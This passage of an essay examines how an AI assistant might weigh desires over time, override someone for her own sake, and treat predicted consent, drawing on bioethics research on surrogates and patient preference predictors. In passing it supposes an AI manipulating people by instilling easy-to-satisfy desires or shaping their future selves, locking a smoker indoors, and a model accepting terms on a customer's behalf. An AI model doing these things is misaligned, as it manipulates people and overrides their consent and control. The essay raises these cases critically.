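The two rules also disagree about whether a desire still counts after the person has given it up. In *Desire, Time, and Ethical Weight*, Bostrom assumes for the sake of argument that satisfying desires is good in itself, and asks how much their timing and duration should matter.

Bostrom imagines two people, Alice and Bob, who live for two hours each. Someone will paint a wall after they die. Throughout her life, Alice wants it painted yellow. Bob wants it blue for his first hour and green for his second. If each minute of wanting a colour counts as one point, yellow gets 120 points and blue and green get 60 each, so the painter should choose yellow. Counting desires instead of minutes would make the colours equal, and would give Bob more influence than Alice merely because he changed his mind. Bostrom concludes that a desire's weight should be proportional to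 how long the person has it, other things being equal.

Bostrom also rejects the view that only a person's latest desire counts. According to special relativity, whether a distant person has changed her mind yet can depend on how fast the observer is moving relative to her. If only the latest desire counted, someone with a fast enough spaceship could escape an obligation by changing speed, which Bostrom finds bizarre. This is a good argument against making "latest" a basic term in ethics, but an assistant in the same town as the person can still use her latest desire as a practical guide, and Bostrom accepts that there are often practical reasons to do so.

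His rule would be awkward for the assistant to use. If the woman has loved walking for thirty years and singing for one, walking gets thirty times the weight, and the assistant may book her another hike. An AI could also exploit the rule by giving people lasting desires that are easy to satisfy. To apply the rule to the smoker, the developer would have to decide whether a desire counts while she isn't thinking about it. If only conscious desires count, ten minutes of wanting to quit at breakfast count for less than forty minutes of craving in the evening. If desires she isn't thinking about also count, her desire to quit may last all day.

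### Overriding someone for her own sake

Sotala justifies sometimes overriding a young child on the grounds that the child will be grateful later, and he applies the same reasoning to people with a mental illness. Later gratitude is a poor test when an AI can influence the person's future self, since the television viewer is grateful too. The AI would at least have to predict whether she would approve if it did nothing to win her approval.

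Drunkenness is the easiest case. Suppose the woman has had three glasses of wine and tells the assistant to send her brother £5,000 tonight. It could wait until morning. Let *q* be the probability that she will be glad it waited, *B* the benefit if she is and *C* the cost if she isn't. Waiting is better when

*q* × *B* > (1 − *q*) × *C*

If waiting would either save her £5,000 or cause her annoyance equivalent to losing £50, the assistant should wait when *q* is above about 1 per cent. If keeping the smoker from the shop is worth £20 to her, and being locked in against her will is as bad for her as losing £1,000, the assistant should lock the front door only when *q* is above 98 per cent.

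As before, siding with the sober woman is a normative assumption. The formula must also include a penalty for overruling her. She might be glad to have kept the money and still object to an assistant that ignores instructions, so her approval of the outcome doesn't determine how large that penalty should be.

False beliefs can justify overriding a person's preferences more often than one might like. In one of Armstrong's examples, someone wants to date a particular person because they believe it will make them happy and respected. If this belief is a delusion, the synthesis keeps the wishes for happiness and respect, and the AI pushes them away from the relationship. This treats the relationship purely as a means to an end, which someone in love might dispute. A friend would probably voice their concern once and then leave the matter alone.

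Mental illness is harder to handle than a state that passes overnight. Someone who is depressed for a year may refuse treatment and sincerely predict that she will never be glad of it. If the illness lasted long enough, a rule that weights desires by their duration could favor the desires she has while ill over the ones she had before. To favor her earlier desires, the developer needs a view about which states of mind are illnesses, and psychiatrists have sometimes been badly wrong about that. American psychiatry, for example, classified homosexuality as a disorder until 1973.

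A small child has no earlier, more competent self to consult, and what she will want as an adult depends on how people treat her now. She may become a musician who is grateful that her parents made her practise the piano, or a different adult who is grateful that they let her play football instead. An AI could simulate both adults perfectly and get an honest endorsement of her upbringing from each, but it would still have to decide which of them the child should become.

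## Whether a predicted answer carries the person's authority

Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that the woman in the mountains would agree to lend her brother the money. She still hasn't agreed, and if she comes home and objects that nobody asked her, it is unclear whether "you would have said yes" is a good reply. Hospitals face this question when a patient is unconscious and can't give the consent doctors normally need.

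### Substituted judgment

Some people write an *advance directive*, which states what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. Most don't, and directives often don't cover the situation that arises. In these cases, most American states tell doctors to turn to a *surrogate*, usually a relative. Surrogates are supposed to use *substituted judgment*, which means making the choice the patient would have made. The main alternative is to choose whatever best promotes the patient's wellbeing.

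*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided and a normative claim that the ethical choice is the one the patient would have made. A perfect simulation of the patient would answer the question but would not support the claim.

### How well families predict

*How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a review of 16 studies of how accurately surrogates predict patients' treatment choices. Researchers gave patients hypothetical scenarios, such as a stroke that leaves them in a coma with little chance of waking, and asked whether they would want doctors to restart their heart. Each patient's surrogate separately predicted the answer. Across 151 scenarios and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the surrogates were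 right about 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate than those appointed by default.

Talking about the patient's wishes beforehand didn't improve accuracy in the review either. According to *I Wish I Knew*, such conversations seem only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know. However, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which earlier discussion was associated with a 29 per cent increase in accuracy.

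Some writers describe surrogates as barely better than chance. On a yes-or-no question a coin would be right half the time, so 68 per cent is clearly better than a coin. But a coin is too easy a comparison when most patients want the same thing. In *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, which used stroke scenarios, 195 of 200 patients wanted a clot-dissolving drug rather than no treatment. Surrogates predicted 96 per cent of the answers correctly, but someone who guessed "yes" for every patient would have got 97.5 per cent. Researchers correct for this with a statistic called *kappa*:

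*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Patients and surrogates each said yes 97.5 per cent of the time, so they would agree by chance with probability 0.975² + 0.025² ≈ 0.951. Their observed agreement was 0.96, which gives a kappa of (0.96 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.18, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. In a scenario about joining a clinical trial, kappa was −0.02. These families knew what people in general want, but could say little about how their own relative differed.

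All these figures come from hypothetical scenarios, and surrogates may do worse in a real crisis, when they are frightened and short of sleep. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 per cent of patients changed their preferences unpredictably, so even an ideal surrogate would make some mistakes.

### Predicting from other patients

If families rely mostly on common preferences, a simple rule might predict as accurately as they do. Shalowitz and colleagues tested one that uses no information about the patient except the medical prognosis. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1 per cent chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and that otherwise they don't. On the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5 per cent of the time and surrogates 78.4 per cent. Both figures are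 higher than 68 per cent, probably because these scenarios were easier.

The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler developed the idea into a formal proposal in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains that their *patient preference predictor* would use large surveys to link treatment preferences with characteristics such as age, gender and religion. *Can an Algorithm be My Healthcare Proxy?* (2020) illustrates this inference with an imaginary app. A patient tells the app that she is strongly religious. In its database, 97 per cent of strongly religious people want life-sustaining treatment in all circumstances, so the app infers that she does too.

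*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used machine learning and data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in health records, and a third used richer information about the person's preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 per cent. How impressive that figure is depends on how many participants wanted resuscitation. The study also tested only one decision, which people can easily imagine.

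### Predicting from the patient's own words

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes a predictor called the P4. Developers would fine-tune a language model on material from the individual patient, such as emails, blog posts, health records and transcripts of conversations with doctors. They could add answers to questions about treatment that the patient gave while well, and train on those answers more times than on, say, a shopping history, so that they count for more. The P4 would predict which treatment the patient would choose, how the patient would want the decision made, and how strong and certain both preferences are.

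In one example, S, a 26-year-old woman, is in a persistent vegetative state, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A predictor based on demographics might find that most young women like her would refuse it, while a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) might find from her writing that she would want it. The P4 would help only if it could detect such differences, and existing digital twins mostly predict what people in general would say.

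Nobody has yet shown that a P4 can do this. In April 2026, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they had not completed a detailed prototype or formally tested one. They are encouraged by the Swiss result and note that two of the researchers behind it had been critics of the P4. But the Swiss models are not language models trained on anyone's writing, so they test a rather different idea.

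A project at Harborview, a hospital in Seattle, is also at an early stage. According to *Should an AI copy of you help decide if you live*, its lead researcher, Ahmad, has spent most of a year on the concept. His models use patients' injuries, medical history, past medical choices and demographics. He hopes the AI surrogates will be right about two-thirds of the time, roughly as often as families are. He can check a prediction only if the patient survives and later says whether it was correct.

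This check leaves out everyone who dies, including patients who die because a model wrongly predicted that they would refuse treatment. Survivors are also imperfect judges because, as Earp and colleagues note, illness may have changed what they want. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing the ability to decide, and comparing what those people say at that point with predictions from earlier data.

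### Whose reasons count, and who decides

Even an accurate predictor may use the wrong kind of information. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* presents the objection that a patient's own values should guide treatment, not correlations with race, age or social class. If S would refuse tube feeding, her reasons would be her own beliefs or fears, not the preferences of other 26-year-olds.

The P4 partly answers this objection because it uses what S herself wrote. Critics reply that it still can't appreciate her reasons. Earp and colleagues think this holds the P4 to a higher standard than families. If S had recently told her husband that she would want tube feeding, doctors would act on his report even if he had no idea why she wanted it. Many patients can't explain their own preferences either.

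This answer is fair for a P4 trained on S's own statements about treatment, but less convincing for one trained on her purchases. Her husband is passing on a decision that S expressed to him, whereas a model using her shopping data predicts a decision she may never have made.

People may also care who decides. Earp and colleagues discuss the philosopher Jakob Mainz's objection that many patients have strong preferences about how others work out what they want. Someone might prefer her sister's judgement even when it is wrong and a computer's is correct. But in one study, only 21.8 per cent of patients still gave priority to involving their family after learning how often relatives misjudge what patients want.

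*Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. They generally thought surrogates should control how it is used, and worried that hospitals might use it to deny expensive care. The other five said they would not use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests.

The P4 would also predict how a patient wants the decision made, but this doesn't settle Mainz's objection. If S objects to anyone inferring her wishes from her emails, a model that reads her emails to discover this has already done what she objects to. Earp and colleagues offer a better solution, which is to ask people in advance whether they want a P4 and what it may read.

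People who were never asked are often those who never wrote an advance directive, and a predictor is most useful for them. Earp and colleagues list several options for these cases, including asking the family, using only public information, or not using a P4 at all, but don't choose between them.

### Dworkin's argument

A more basic objection is that even a perfect predictor with ideal data can show only that a patient would have consented. When she actually consents, she exercises a power to make permissible something that would otherwise be an assault.

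Ronald Dworkin made this point in *The Original Position* (1973) against John Rawls, who had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would agree to them if they did not know their own talents and ambitions. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". In his example, the owner of a painting doesn't know on Monday that it is valuable, and would sell it for $100 if someone offered. On Tuesday he learns what it is worth. The fact that he would have agreed on Monday doesn't make it fair for a court to force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. By the same reasoning, the assistant can't justify the loan by what the woman would have said before she knew about her brother's gambling debts.

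In another of Dworkin's examples, poker players discover in the middle of a hand that a card is missing. One of them is about to win and refuses to throw in the hand. The others say he would have agreed to throw it in if they had discussed it before the game. Dworkin thinks their real argument is that throwing in the hand is fair, and he thinks the imaginary agreement adds nothing to that argument.

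He makes an exception for a doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding and has every reason to think he would consent to a transfusion. This expected consent helps to justify the transfusion, even if the man later converts to a religion that forbids it and he condemns the doctor. His will was already inclined towards the transfusion at the time, so he lost nothing by not being asked.

The exception covers a prediction of what someone would say now, as she is, in her actual circumstances. It gives much less support to schemes that rely on what she would conclude after a thousand years of reflection, because she may not now be inclined toward that conclusion. Those schemes need another reason to act on the conclusion, such as that it is wise.

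Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, argues that Dworkin's objection misses theories that use hypothetical consent to justify moral principles. People have a duty not to harm others whether or not they have agreed to it, so it doesn't matter that a hypothetical agreement fails to bind them as a real one would. This defence is plausible, but it doesn't help the doctor or the assistant, because actual consent normally matters for surgery and loans.

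### What hypothetical consent can do

Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, gives a defence that does apply to patients. He starts from an argument that extends Dworkin's point about the poker game:

1. A transfusion is permissible because the patient would consent to it.
2. She would consent because of certain reasons, such as wanting to live.
3. So the transfusion is permissible because of those reasons.
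4. So her hypothetical consent does no work.

Enoch rejects the last step. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, but several structures can make it soluble. If a biological effect depends only on the substance dissolving, solubility explains the effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, a patient might consent to a transfusion because she fears death, trusts doctors or wants to finish a philosophy paper. If the transfusion would be permissible in each case, it is permissible because she would consent, whatever her reason. This removes one argument that hypothetical consent can never make a treatment permissible, but it doesn't prove that it ever does.

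Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion. One is a Christian Scientist who would refuse on religious grounds. The other is terrified of needles and regards the fear as a nuisance. Enoch thinks treating the second patient is permissible and treating the first is at least more troubling. Predicting the patients' answers doesn't distinguish the two cases, because both would say no. Overriding the religious refusal attacks a commitment that the patient endorses and that is central to who she is, while overriding the fear does not.

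A doctor therefore needs a simulation to report whether the person endorses the answer, as well as the "yes" or "no" itself. The smoker, for example, may not endorse her craving. Reporting this requires the kind of information about meta-preferences that Armstrong tried to collect.

Enoch separates two concerns that actual consent can serve. *Nonalienation* is a person's interest in living by her deep commitments, and *sovereignty* is her interest in having the final say. He concludes that hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation but not sovereignty. A correct prediction can keep a treatment in line with what the Christian Scientist cares about, but it can't give her the final say, because she hasn't expressed a choice.

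### Evidence and permission

Someone can use a simulated answer as *evidence* of what a person wants or what would respect her commitments, or as *permission*, treating it as her consent so that nobody needs to ask her. Greater accuracy makes the answer stronger evidence but does not make it permission. A bank clerk who has known a customer for thirty years may be certain that she would approve a transfer, but still needs her signature.

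There is also a practical reason not to count a simulated yes as consent. Consent protects people partly because they can withhold it, and that power would pass to whoever ran the simulation. A company could have its model of a customer accept new terms on her behalf, and she might never find out.

For an unconscious patient, evidence of what she would want may be all that anyone can get, and waiting also has consequences. Doctors can reasonably combine a prediction with what the family says and the medical facts. They have less reason to rely on the prediction if she is likely to wake before the decision is due.

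When the assistant can still ask the person, a prediction can help it prepare the question. The assistant can use the prediction to decide which options to mention first, draft a reply for her to approve, or notice that she is about to agree to something she usually regrets. For trivial matters, it may go ahead without asking. Enoch credits Tom Dougherty with the example of gently touching a sleeping passenger at the last stop, assuming the passenger would want to be woken.

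Once she answers, her answer settles what the assistant may do with her money, even if the simulation predicted a different one. The simulation may sometimes be better evidence of what she wants, such as when she has been drinking. That could justify waiting until morning to send the money if she says yes while drunk. It would not justify sending the money after she says no, even if the simulation predicts that she would agree when sober.

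People can also give real permission in advance for decisions a simulation will help make. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion by Ballantyne and Style that a P4 could fill in a draft advance directive, which the person would then correct and approve while still able to. That approval makes the whole directive the person's own, including the parts the P4 guessed. Likewise, before leaving for the mountains, the woman could tell the assistant to order whatever groceries it predicts she would like, up to £80. The authority for the order comes from her instruction, which she can withdraw.

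She gave no such instruction about the loan, so it should normally wait for her return. If her brother will lose his flat before then, the case looks more like the bleeding man's, since nobody can reach her in time. But the transfusion was meant to help the man who couldn't consent, while the loan would help her brother at her expense, so even his urgent need doesn't replace her consent.
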